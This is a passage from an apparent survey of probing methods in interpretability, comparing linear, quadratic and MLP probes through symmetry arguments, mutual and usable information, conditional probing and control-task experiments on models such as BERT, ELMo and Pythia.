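This score is a sum of products, each multiplying an activation from one position by an activation from the other, so in general a linear probe given both vectors cannot compute it. The score then sets the weight of a copy and does not itself appear in the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues list this as a limitation of their theory, and say that features that work through such gating may not have a fixed direction.

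### The argument from symmetry

The numbers in a representation depend on a choice of coordinates that training makes more or less arbitrarily. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that this freedom limits which probes a researcher should use. They start with two networks that give identical scores on every input. Let h(x) and h′(x) be their final-layer vectors, both with d entries, and let U and U′ be their output matrices, so that

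U h(x) = U′ h′(x) for every x.

They assume that the vectors h(x) span all d dimensions and that both matrices have rank d. Now pick d linearly independent rows of U and call the square matrix they form U_d. The same rows of U′ form a matrix U′_d, which is also invertible under these assumptions. Since U′_d h′(x) = U_d h(x),

h′(x) = (U′_d)⁻¹U_d h(x).

A single invertible matrix, G = (U′_d)⁻¹U_d, therefore turns one network's vectors into the other's for every input. If the output layers have bias terms, the map can also include a shift, which makes it affine, h′ = Gh + t. The same holds with softmax, because two networks that give the same probabilities have scores that differ only by a constant shared across tokens, and subtracting one token's score from the rest removes that constant.

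Two real networks never produce exactly the same scores, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the root-mean-square difference between the scores is at most ε, a linear map aligns the vectors with a root-mean-square error of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second network's output matrix. The bound is weak when σ is small, because the networks' vectors can then differ a lot in directions that hardly affect the scores.

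Suppose two networks behave identically and their representations are related by h′ = Gh + t, with G invertible. If a probe f reads a property from h, then f(G⁻¹(h′ − t)) gives the same score on every input using h′. A family of probes that contains f should therefore also contain this function of h′. Otherwise, a property could seem accessible in one network and inaccessible in the other. Linear probes meet this requirement, since a weighted sum of the entries of G⁻¹(h′ − t) is a weighted sum of the entries of h′ plus a constant. Sparse probes do not, and weight decay also treats the two networks differently, because sparsity and the size of the weights depend on the coordinates.

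This requirement alone would allow the set of all continuous functions, so Lee and Kondor also require a probe family to be shallow. A family is shallow if its scores form a finite-dimensional linear space, in which every probe is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. They prove that the only nonzero shallow families preserved by every affine change are the polynomials up to some fixed degree ℓ. Constants have degree 0, linear probes have degree 1, and quadratic probes, which add products of pairs of activations, have degree 2.

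In one dimension, a finite-dimensional space of continuous functions that is closed under shifts of x contains only sums of terms of the form xᵏe^(λx), where λ may be complex, which covers sines and cosines. If the space is also closed under stretching x, it must contain e^(2λx), e^(3λx) and so on whenever it contains e^(λx). A finite-dimensional space cannot contain all of these unless λ is zero, so only polynomials remain.

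### What the symmetry leaves open

Lee and Kondor's theorem does not favour linear probes over quadratic ones, since both meet its criterion. The usual preference for linear probes therefore has to rest on simplicity or on how the network uses its representations. Size is one consideration, because a full quadratic probe on 5,120 activations has over 13 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore often use a rank-one version, which multiplies two weighted sums of the activations and adds a third.

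The theorem also excludes MLP probes with m hidden units, because they do not form a linear space. The sum of two such probes can require 2m hidden units. They do remain in the same class under affine changes of coordinates, since the first layer can absorb the change. Rank-one quadratic probes also fail to form a linear space, because the sum of two products is not usually a single product, but Lee and Kondor use them anyway. If a probe's size is limited by its number of hidden units instead, the symmetry argument gives no reason to reject an MLP.

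In practice, MLP probes depended on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor took vectors from Pythia-70m, a small language model, reduced them to 29 coordinates, and retrained several kinds of probe after each of 20 random affine changes. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Linear probes averaged 0.969, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across the changes. An MLP with a similar number of parameters averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.188. Since the MLP family itself is stable under affine changes, the instability must come from training.

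The proof covers only the final layer. In earlier layers, two models could compute the same outputs differently, and their vectors need not be related in any simple way. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that intermediate layers may obey weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could allow other families of probes. The coordinates of the neurons inside an MLP layer are not arbitrary, so a sparse probe makes sense there even though it fails the symmetry requirement.

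### Testing the polynomial hierarchy

The first tests use artificial data. Lee and Kondor placed two features with values ±1 in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could detect when the two were equal. Linear probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501 and full quadratic probes 1.000. They also placed 2N points around a circle with alternating labels, for N from 2 to 8. Polynomial probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance, and those of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points. These results confirm the mathematics but cannot show which degree a probe needs for a trained network.

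The test on subject–verb agreement uses real language models. An English subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural, so agreement depends on the product of two number features. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties on each word's vector, so each pair of words had 60 scores. They then trained another probe, called a head, to predict agreement from these scores.

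| Model | Linear head | Rank-one quadratic head | Full quadratic head | Gain of rank-one over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 | 20.0 points |

The full quadratic head has more freedom than the rank-one head but does worse, probably because it overfits. Its AUROC on the training data was at least 0.995 on all three models. The linear head's AUROC is above 0.5, perhaps because singular words are more common. A pair of singular words is then more likely to come from the agreeing class, and a weighted sum can detect that.

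Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, to keep the head from recognising sentences. The model therefore never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed, so a large gain from multiplication is not evidence that the models encode agreement nonlinearly. The head did the multiplication, using number features that linear probes had already found. When Lee and Kondor trained probes on the two words' raw activations instead, adding products of matching activations raised AUROC by only 3 to 9 points over a linear probe.

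A test with sentences such as "A is true. B is false." has the same limit. Linear probes identified each statement's truth value perfectly at every layer tested, and a head needed degree 2 to compute the XOR of two truth values and degree 3 for the parity of three. The heads received only the scores for the separate statements, so they could not have detected an XOR that the network had computed and stored along a separate direction. The required degree was the same at every layer because it depends on the task, not the network.

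Quadratic probes also offer no advantage when a property is linearly decodable. A linear probe with 513 parameters, trained for 38 seconds to tell singular words from plural ones in Pythia-70m, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919. A full quadratic probe with 131,841 parameters reached 0.917 after 44 minutes of training.

### A direction that people can use

For a property with two values, a linear probe is one vector w and a constant. Moving h a given distance along w changes the score by the same amount for every input, whereas the change in an MLP probe's score depends on where h starts. Researchers can look for the inputs that score highest along w, compare w with the vectors of other probes, or add a multiple of w to h and see what the network does. *Beyond linear regression* lists two similar arguments from neuroscience, that linear maps give each feature an interpretable weight and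 that they make it easier to compare how well different sets of features predict the data.

Restricting the probe also limits what a researcher can claim. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for matching a network's states to a computation may allow researchers to make too many claims about what the network represents.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give an account of what a linear probe's weights do. They propose that networks store structures as sums of pairs, each made of a content and a position. The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

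f₂r₁ᵀ + f₁r₂ᵀ + f₇r₃ᵀ,

where the f vectors represent the digits and the r vectors the positions. If the position vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector u₂ whose product with r₂ is 1 and with the others is 0. Multiplying the sum by u₂ returns f₁, the digit in second place. A linear probe for the second digit can do the same thing. Zhang and McCoy fitted models of this form to several networks and built probes from them, and these performed comparably to ordinary trained probes. Their inputs were sequences of six digits and sentences with a fixed subject, verb and object, so it remains to be seen how well the account fits freer text.

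A linear probe trained on one network can also work on another. Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and kept only the directions that at least one probe uses. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and Mistral-7B and fitted a linear map to align the two models' vectors. Without any labels for Mistral, the sentiment probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 on Mistral, compared with 0.975 on Qwen. The toxicity probe fell from 0.976 to 0.926, and the probe for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions, fell from 0.974 to 0.669. Some of the signal for jailbreaks and toxicity lies in the vocabulary. A classifier given only the words and word pairs that occurred in the text reached 0.981 for jailbreaks and 0.903 for toxicity.

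The direction a probe finds may not be the direction along which the network stores the property. Suppose one activation is a + n and another is n, where a is the property and n is noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so its weight vector is w = (1, −1), but changing a affects only the first activation. Editing the representation along w also changes the second activation, which does not depend on a. Comparing the directions of two probes is also a problem, because the angle between their weight vectors depends on the choice of coordinates.

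A linear probe can also succeed for a reason unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separate deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in a language model. Their balanced accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32, and a permutation test ruled out luck. But differences in task format explained the entire separation, and the model's reasoning behaviour was the same in all three modes. Interventions showed no functional link between the separation and the reasoning. Restricting a probe to a linear map stops it from computing complicated functions, but the researcher still has to find out which property of the data it detects.

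### The objection that training does not aim at linear separability

Saphra and Lopez, in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), object that training does not aim to make anything linearly separable in a network's intermediate layers. Only the output layer has to read its input linearly. Earlier layers can pass on information in any form the rest of the network can use, so a linear probe's low score may only mean that the information is encoded nonlinearly.

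Saphra and Lopez trained classifiers to predict word tags from a language model's vectors at different points in its training. The classifiers' results stayed fairly stable even though the vectors changed substantially in ways that affected the model's accuracy. They concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying how a network learns. The classifiers contained a ReLU, which made them nonlinear, so this failure is not specific to linear probes.

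Saphra and Lopez preferred a method called SVCCA for this purpose. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (*SVCCA*, 2017) designed it to compare two representations without being affected by affine changes of coordinates, and Lee and Kondor later required much the same of probes. But SVCCA detects correlations between weighted sums of activations, so it can miss nonlinear relationships too.

Alain and Bengio had already accepted the premise of the objection. They describe the rise in linear separability with depth as an indirect consequence of the constraint on the last layer. Their explanation answers the objection for the labels the network learns to predict, but does little to answer it for other properties, such as the depth of a sentence's parse tree in a network that predicts the next word.

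The pattern across layers fits this distinction. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023), which tests its theory on speech models, reports that the information a linear probe recovers often peaks in the middle of a network. Later layers can't add information about the input (the data processing inequality), so the rise before the peak must come from the information becoming easier to read linearly. The fall afterwards could mean that the network discards the information or only that it becomes harder to read linearly.

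Another reply relies on the linear step at the start of every layer. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum, so training pushes intermediate layers to make some quantities linearly decodable. But these are the quantities that the neurons use, and they may not include the property a researcher has chosen. In the network that Geiger and colleagues describe, the hidden units use x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and a single threshold on either difference cannot separate cases where x₁ and x₂ are equal from cases where they differ.

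A more modest defence treats a linear probe's score as evidence about whether information is linearly decodable, which is a narrower question than whether it is present. Lee and colleagues take this position, and cite a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. On this reading, Saphra and Lopez's objection undermines conclusions drawn from a linear probe's failure but not those drawn from its success.

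*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) keeps the idea of imitating the next stage but drops the assumption that this stage is linear. It argues that a probe should measure how much information a particular component of the network could use, so the probe should have the same architecture as that component. For the output layer, the probe is a linear map followed by softmax, as Alain and Bengio proposed. For an attention head's choice of position, the probe multiplies two vectors together, as the head does. If the component is expressive enough, a probe that mirrors it should be able to extract all the relevant information, and the same reasoning that supported a linear probe for the output layer then supports a powerful one.

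## The information-theoretic argument for complex probes

A probe that copies a network component needs only as much power as that component, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is. Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much information a representation contains about a property. Pimentel's group takes this description literally, in terms of mutual information, the standard measure in information theory.

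### From a probe's loss to bits

Let Y be the label of an input drawn at random and R the network's representation of that input. The label's entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, for someone who has not seen R. Two equally common labels give one bit, and four give two. The conditional entropy H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has seen R and knows the true probability p(y | r) of each label. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

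I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a probe estimates them. If the probe gives label y the probability q(y | r), its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y | r). This is the usual training loss in bits, and it splits into two parts:

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q). It is zero if the probe's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore never below H(Y | R), and

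I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R).

So every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one. The loss must be measured on held-out data, because a probe that memorises its training labels can push its training loss below H(Y | R). On this view, the only reason to regularise a probe is to lower its held-out loss, and there is no need to stop it from doing the task itself.

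For example, suppose that half the sentences in a data set are in the past tense and half in the present, so that H(Y) is one bit. Suppose also that R always leaves one of the two tenses with a probability of 90%. Then H(Y | R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Three probes all choose the likelier tense every time, but with different confidence:

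| Probability the probe gives the likelier tense | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The second probe's bound is exact because its probabilities are the true ones. The first probe is underconfident and the third is overconfident, so their bounds are loose by 0.17 and 0.21 bits, although all three probes have the same accuracy. A researcher who doesn't know the true probabilities can tell that the second probe is the best of the three, but not whether a more flexible probe would give a tighter bound.

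### The sentence sets the total

A network computes R from the sentence S and nothing else, so by the data processing inequality R cannot contain more information about Y than S does. If the network also gives every sentence a different representation, then S is a function of R, and the same inequality holds in the other direction. Together they give

I(Y; R) = I(Y; S).

Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and produces a vector for each word. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so we don't need a probe to find out whether the information is present. A perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its own grammar, which is a fact about the language, not about BERT. Their advice to use the best probe is therefore awkward, because a better probe gets closer to a number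 that is the same for every network that preserves the sentence.

The equality depends on the assumption that no two sentences share a representation. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuous space of vectors, so a coincidence is infinitely unlikely. That reasoning holds for vectors placed at random, but training does not place them at random. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the assumption almost surely holds for decoder-only transformers, even after training. The squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, which rules out the first case. In the second case, random starting weights almost surely fall outside the set, and gradient descent does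 not move them into it. The proof does not cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only model, or quantisation, which rounds a network's numbers to fewer digits and can make two vectors identical.

For a single word, the comparison also depends on the type of network. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* notes that in a decoder-only model, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position. In "love is blind", such a model's vector for "love" contains no information from the next two words, which show that "love" is a noun here. The vector can match the information in the text so far, but not in the whole sentence.

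### Control functions and the BERT measurements

Since the total is fixed, Pimentel and colleagues measure how much of it comes from context. A control function c discards part of the representation. Theirs map each of BERT's vectors back to the word it stands for and then look up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is

I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)),

which cannot be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels instead and leave the representation alone.

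The group compared multilingual BERT in eleven languages with fastText word vectors, which are trained in advance on large amounts of text, and with one-hot codes. One-hot codes only identify the word, so the probe has to learn a vector for each word from the labelled examples. For each comparison they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen sizes and dropout rates, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and used its test loss as the estimate. The probes predicted either a word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

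| Task and language | H(Y) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Loss with one-hot codes | Estimated gain of BERT over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
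| Grammatical relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, but it did so on grammatical relations in all eleven, with the largest gain, 0.55 bits, in English. Pimentel and colleagues express the English gain as 12% more information and conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline. But the 12% is a share of the label's total entropy, and knowing the word alone removes most of that entropy. fastText leaves one bit of uncertainty about English grammatical relations, and BERT removes more than half of it.

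The negative gain for Turkish cannot be real. The group calculates the gain by subtracting one lower bound from another, so the result is not itself a bound. As they acknowledge, it is off by the difference between the two probes' KL terms. The comparison of fastText with one-hot codes shows how large such errors can be. Both identify the word (provided that no two words share a fastText vector), so they have the same mutual information with the label. Yet the estimate from the English part-of-speech probe was 0.25 bits lower with one-hot codes than with fastText, and the Turkish estimate was 0.65 bits lower. In all eleven languages this gap was larger than the gap between BERT and fastText. The measurements, which were meant to estimate total information, largely reflect how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector.

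Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, but they object that nobody had defined ease of extraction well. They also argue that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is wide enough. They ask researchers to study ease of extraction instead of the amount of information.

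### Whether the probe has learned the task

Pimentel and colleagues reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between reading a property from the representation and learning the task. They call it a false dichotomy, since a probe that learns the task better gives a better estimate of the information. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the same equation:

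H_q(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(Y; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The loss can be low because the mutual information is high or because the KL term is small, which means the probe has learned the task well. The result about BERT strengthens this reply. If several representations all preserve the sentence, they have the same mutual information with the label, and any difference between their losses comes from the KL term. Pimentel and colleagues treat this term as estimation error, but for such representations it is the only thing that comparing their losses can measure.

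Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions are closely related when both are measured in cross-entropy. Each method subtracts the loss on the real task from the loss on a control, and its error is the difference between two KL terms, up to a constant. Their derivation treats the control labels as independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which one can usually identify from the representation. This dependence changes the constant but not the form of the result.

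Their experiment supports the claim less well. They trained probes in more than 10,000 settings to predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT, then ranked the settings by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in cross-entropy. The rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because replacing accuracy with cross-entropy within either method gave similarly low correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. With correlations this low, the choice of criterion can change which probe a researcher picks.

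### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to whoever has to use it. They begin with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone without that power. So they fix a family V of models, here called readers, and allow only those. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can reach or approach:

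H_V(Y | R) = inf over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(Y | R).

Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss among readers that ignore R. Usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

The family V must include readers that ignore R, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear and MLP probes with a constant term, H_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy, so adding readers to V can raise usable information, up to the mutual information, but never lower it.

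The earlier XOR example shows how usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose one layer stores au + bv and the next adds the product term (ab)w. Whether a and b agree has an entropy of one bit.

| Measure (bits) | au + bv | au + bv + (ab)w |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 |
| Usable information, linear readers | 0 | 1 |
| Usable information, MLP readers with two hidden units | 1 | 1 |

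The best linear probe on the first vector has a loss of log 2, or one bit, so it gains nothing from the representation. On the second vector, a linear probe's loss approaches zero as its weights grow. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such a rise in usable information does not violate the data processing inequality, because the computation creates no new information.

Any limit on the size of the weights also defines a family of probes. Suppose the weight vector has length at most 1. The best probe on the second vector then gives every correct answer a margin of 1, with a loss of log₂(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.45 bits, so 0.55 bits are usable. If the network stores the product more weakly, as 0.1(ab)w, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and only 0.07 bits are usable. The probe classifies every input correctly in both cases. A penalty on the weights can therefore remove most of the usable information even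 if it leaves every decision boundary available. This also means that a comparison in bits depends on the scale of the activations, even where a comparison in accuracy does not.

Usable information also depends on which inputs the data contain. According to *Logical Activation Functions* (2021), a network with one hidden ReLU layer solves XOR by joining two of the four regions into a stripe, which gives wrong answers beyond the range of the training data. If the data include only the four original points, the usable information for such networks is still a full bit.

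*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a similar rise in trained networks. Two transformers had learned to predict a row of cells in which each cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbours' values but predicted the XOR only at chance. After the second layer, they predicted it with 98.4% accuracy. These figures are accuracies, not bits, and part of the rise may also come from an increase in mutual information. This is possible because the data processing inequality applies to the vectors at all positions together, so a single position can gain information when attention copies it from elsewhere.

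Usable information also has a statistical advantage over mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Estimates from one common method cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it processes at once. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information, which depends on the complexity of the probe family. For linear probes with bounded weights that predict a numerical property, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times as many examples halve it. The bound is looser for richer families, so the powerful probes whose usable information comes closest to the mutual information also need more data for a reliable estimate.

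### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this theory to reject the premise of the argument for complex probes. A representation that replaced each sentence with a unique whole number would have the same mutual information with every property as BERT's vectors do, although BERT's vectors are plainly more useful. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from the data processing inequality that probing may make little sense, but Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

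Limits on the probe also change how researchers compare a representation R with a simpler baseline B, such as fixed word vectors. The usual method trains one probe on each and subtracts the scores. If the probes are unlimited and B can be computed from R, the difference in mutual information with the label Y equals I(Y; R | B), the information about Y that R adds beyond B. Pimentel and colleagues interpret their gain this way. With limited probes, the difference in scores may not match this added information, because R may contain the information in B in a form that the probe cannot extract.

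Suppose a property Y has four equally common values, which depend on two yes-or-no facts. The baseline B encodes the first fact directly. The representation R encodes the second fact directly, but the first only as the XOR of two other features. A linear probe gets one bit from either vector, so subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's shows no gain. From both vectors together it gets two bits, one more than from the baseline alone. Conditional probing measures this extra information by training one probe on B concatenated with R and another on B concatenated with a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates I_V(R → Y | B).

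Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing with linear probes on ELMo, an older language model with one layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that take context into account. Measured by subtraction, the first contextual layer added 0.20 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss disappeared. For grammatical relations, the gap between the layers shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 bits. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, linear probes could still read the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lacked in much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. The information that faded was already in the word vectors. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

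### Readers who learn from examples

Usable information is defined by the best reader in the family, which a researcher would need unlimited data to find. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead uses a reader that starts from a prior belief and updates it on N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is how much this reader's expected loss falls when it can use the representation R as well as the label frequencies. Unlike mutual information, it changes as the reader sees more examples, can increase when a network processes the input, and can be negative.

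In their illustration of negative information, two variables are independent, but the reader initially believes that they tend to match. If each variable has two equally likely values and the reader gives a match a probability of 2/3, its average loss when predicting one variable from the other is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.08 bits. This is 0.08 bits more than the one bit it would lose on average if it ignored the second variable.

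As the amount of data N grows, the prior matters less. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions, Bayesian information converges to mutual information if the true probabilities are among those the reader considers possible, and to usable information if they are not. One framework therefore covers both the advice to use powerful probes and the practice of using restricted ones, as different limits. Description length also takes the amount of data into account, but it grows without bound.

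They trained probes with up to two hidden layers on 50 sample sizes, from a single example to all the available data, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. They could not compute the full posterior over the weights, so they used its most probable point, which amounts to training with weight decay. With little data, random word vectors gave much less part-of-speech information than fastText. In English they nearly caught up with enough data, as the theory predicts when both representations identify the word. With few examples of grammatical relations, BERT and two related models had negative information because probes overfitted their long vectors and did worse than label frequencies alone. FastText had positive information even then. With the full English data, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, had the best representation.

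This framework defines ease of extraction by how many examples a probe needs, not by how complex the probe is. Pimentel and Cotterell call it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information. But a learning curve also depends on the probe's model family and prior, so they had to choose a probe too. They used an MLP with a particular strength of weight decay.

### Choosing the family of readers

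A linear probe's held-out loss gives a lower bound on the information that linear probes can use, and so also on the total information. If the probe fails, the total may still be high, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes of highly nonlinear encodings. The dispute between linear and complex probes is therefore partly about which quantity to measure, and usable information is equally well defined for either kind of probe.

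Hewitt and colleagues treat the family of probes as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. The linear readout argument is one such reason. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Cotterell and two colleagues, 2022) matches the family to the component that reads the representation, in this case an attention head. It estimates the total information about an English sentence's syntax tree at 31.2 bits. A newly trained probe with the architecture of an attention head extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa.

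These shares, between 82% and 90%, may be slightly too high, because the total was estimated from a deep network's loss and is probably too low. The choice of probe family made a larger difference. Many earlier syntax probes in effect replaced an attention head's two matrices with a single one, and that restriction alone lowered the best result for English from 28 bits to 23. The 28 bits are also only what a head could extract if its weights had been trained for this task. When the group replaced the probe's weights with those of BERT's own heads, none of the heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled a syntax tree.

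## Experiments that vary a probe's regularisation

Hewitt and Liang used their control tasks to compare several kinds of probe under six kinds of constraint, to find out which constraints keep a probe from memorising. They ran these experiments on ELMo, an older language model.

### How a control task works

A word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe gives each token one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The control task gives each word type one of the same 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often the real tags occur. If "dog" gets tag 17, every "dog" in the training and test sentences has that tag, whatever its role in the sentence.

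ELMo was trained before these labels were drawn, so its vectors cannot encode them. Each word's label is also drawn independently, so knowing the label of "dog" doesn't help predict the label of "cat". To do better than guessing, a probe must identify the word from its vector and have memorised that word's label. It can only guess on words that never occurred in its training data. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in that data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

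Hewitt's blog post about this work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses a toy language to explain why memorising words distorts a probe's score. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and the network does not distinguish R from S. A probe that reads only the network's own distinctions will confuse the two. But if the network's vectors also identify each word, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. Its high score will then wrongly suggest that the network distinguishes R from S.

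The second task is to predict dependency edges. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head; for example, a subject attaches to its verb. The probe has to pick each word's head from all the words in the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three behaviours: its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probe has to memorise one of only three behaviours per word type, but it must also recognise the first and last words of the sentence.

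### The probes and their settings

For tagging, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with MLP probes that had one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which gives word j the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ as a possible head of word i. They trained the probes on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with grammatical labels. By default, the MLP probes had 1,000 hidden units, the linear and bilinear probes had unrestricted matrices, and none used dropout or weight decay. Hewitt and Liang then tightened one constraint at a time.

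| Constraint | Default | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or hidden units (tagging) | 1,000 | 45, 10, 4, 2 |
| Rank or hidden units (edges) | 1,000 | 100, 50, 10, 5 |
| Dropout probability | 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Maximum training steps | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

A rank limit of 45 does not constrain the linear tagging probe, which has only 45 classes.

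### Results for part-of-speech tagging

The probes differed very little in tagging accuracy and a great deal in how well they memorised. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Setting | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
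| MLP, one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All nine tagging scores are within half a point of one another, while the control scores range from 64.0 to 94.1. With default settings, the MLP with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on tagging and by 21.6 on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's small advantage in tagging may come from its greater capacity rather than from the representation. A difference of 0.1 points means little anyway, because they report accuracy on the development set, which they also used to decide when to stop training.

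Dropout made the linear probe more selective and both MLPs less selective. A likely reason is that generalisation also helps on the control task. The probe has to recognise "dog" in new contexts to label it correctly, so if dropout makes a large MLP better at this, its control accuracy rises.

The difference between linear and MLP probes remains when they have the same number of weights. Leaving out constants, the rank-10 linear probe has exactly as many weights as the MLP with one hidden layer of 10 units, because both reduce the vector to ten numbers and compute 45 scores from these. (One sentence in the paper gives this MLP 45 units, but the caption of the results table gives 10.) Only the MLP has a ReLU between the two steps, and it scores 16.6 points higher on the control task. A linear probe assigns each label a single convex region of the space, with no dents or gaps. Such regions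 fit the control task badly because words with the same random label are scattered, whereas the MLP can bend a region or split it into pieces.

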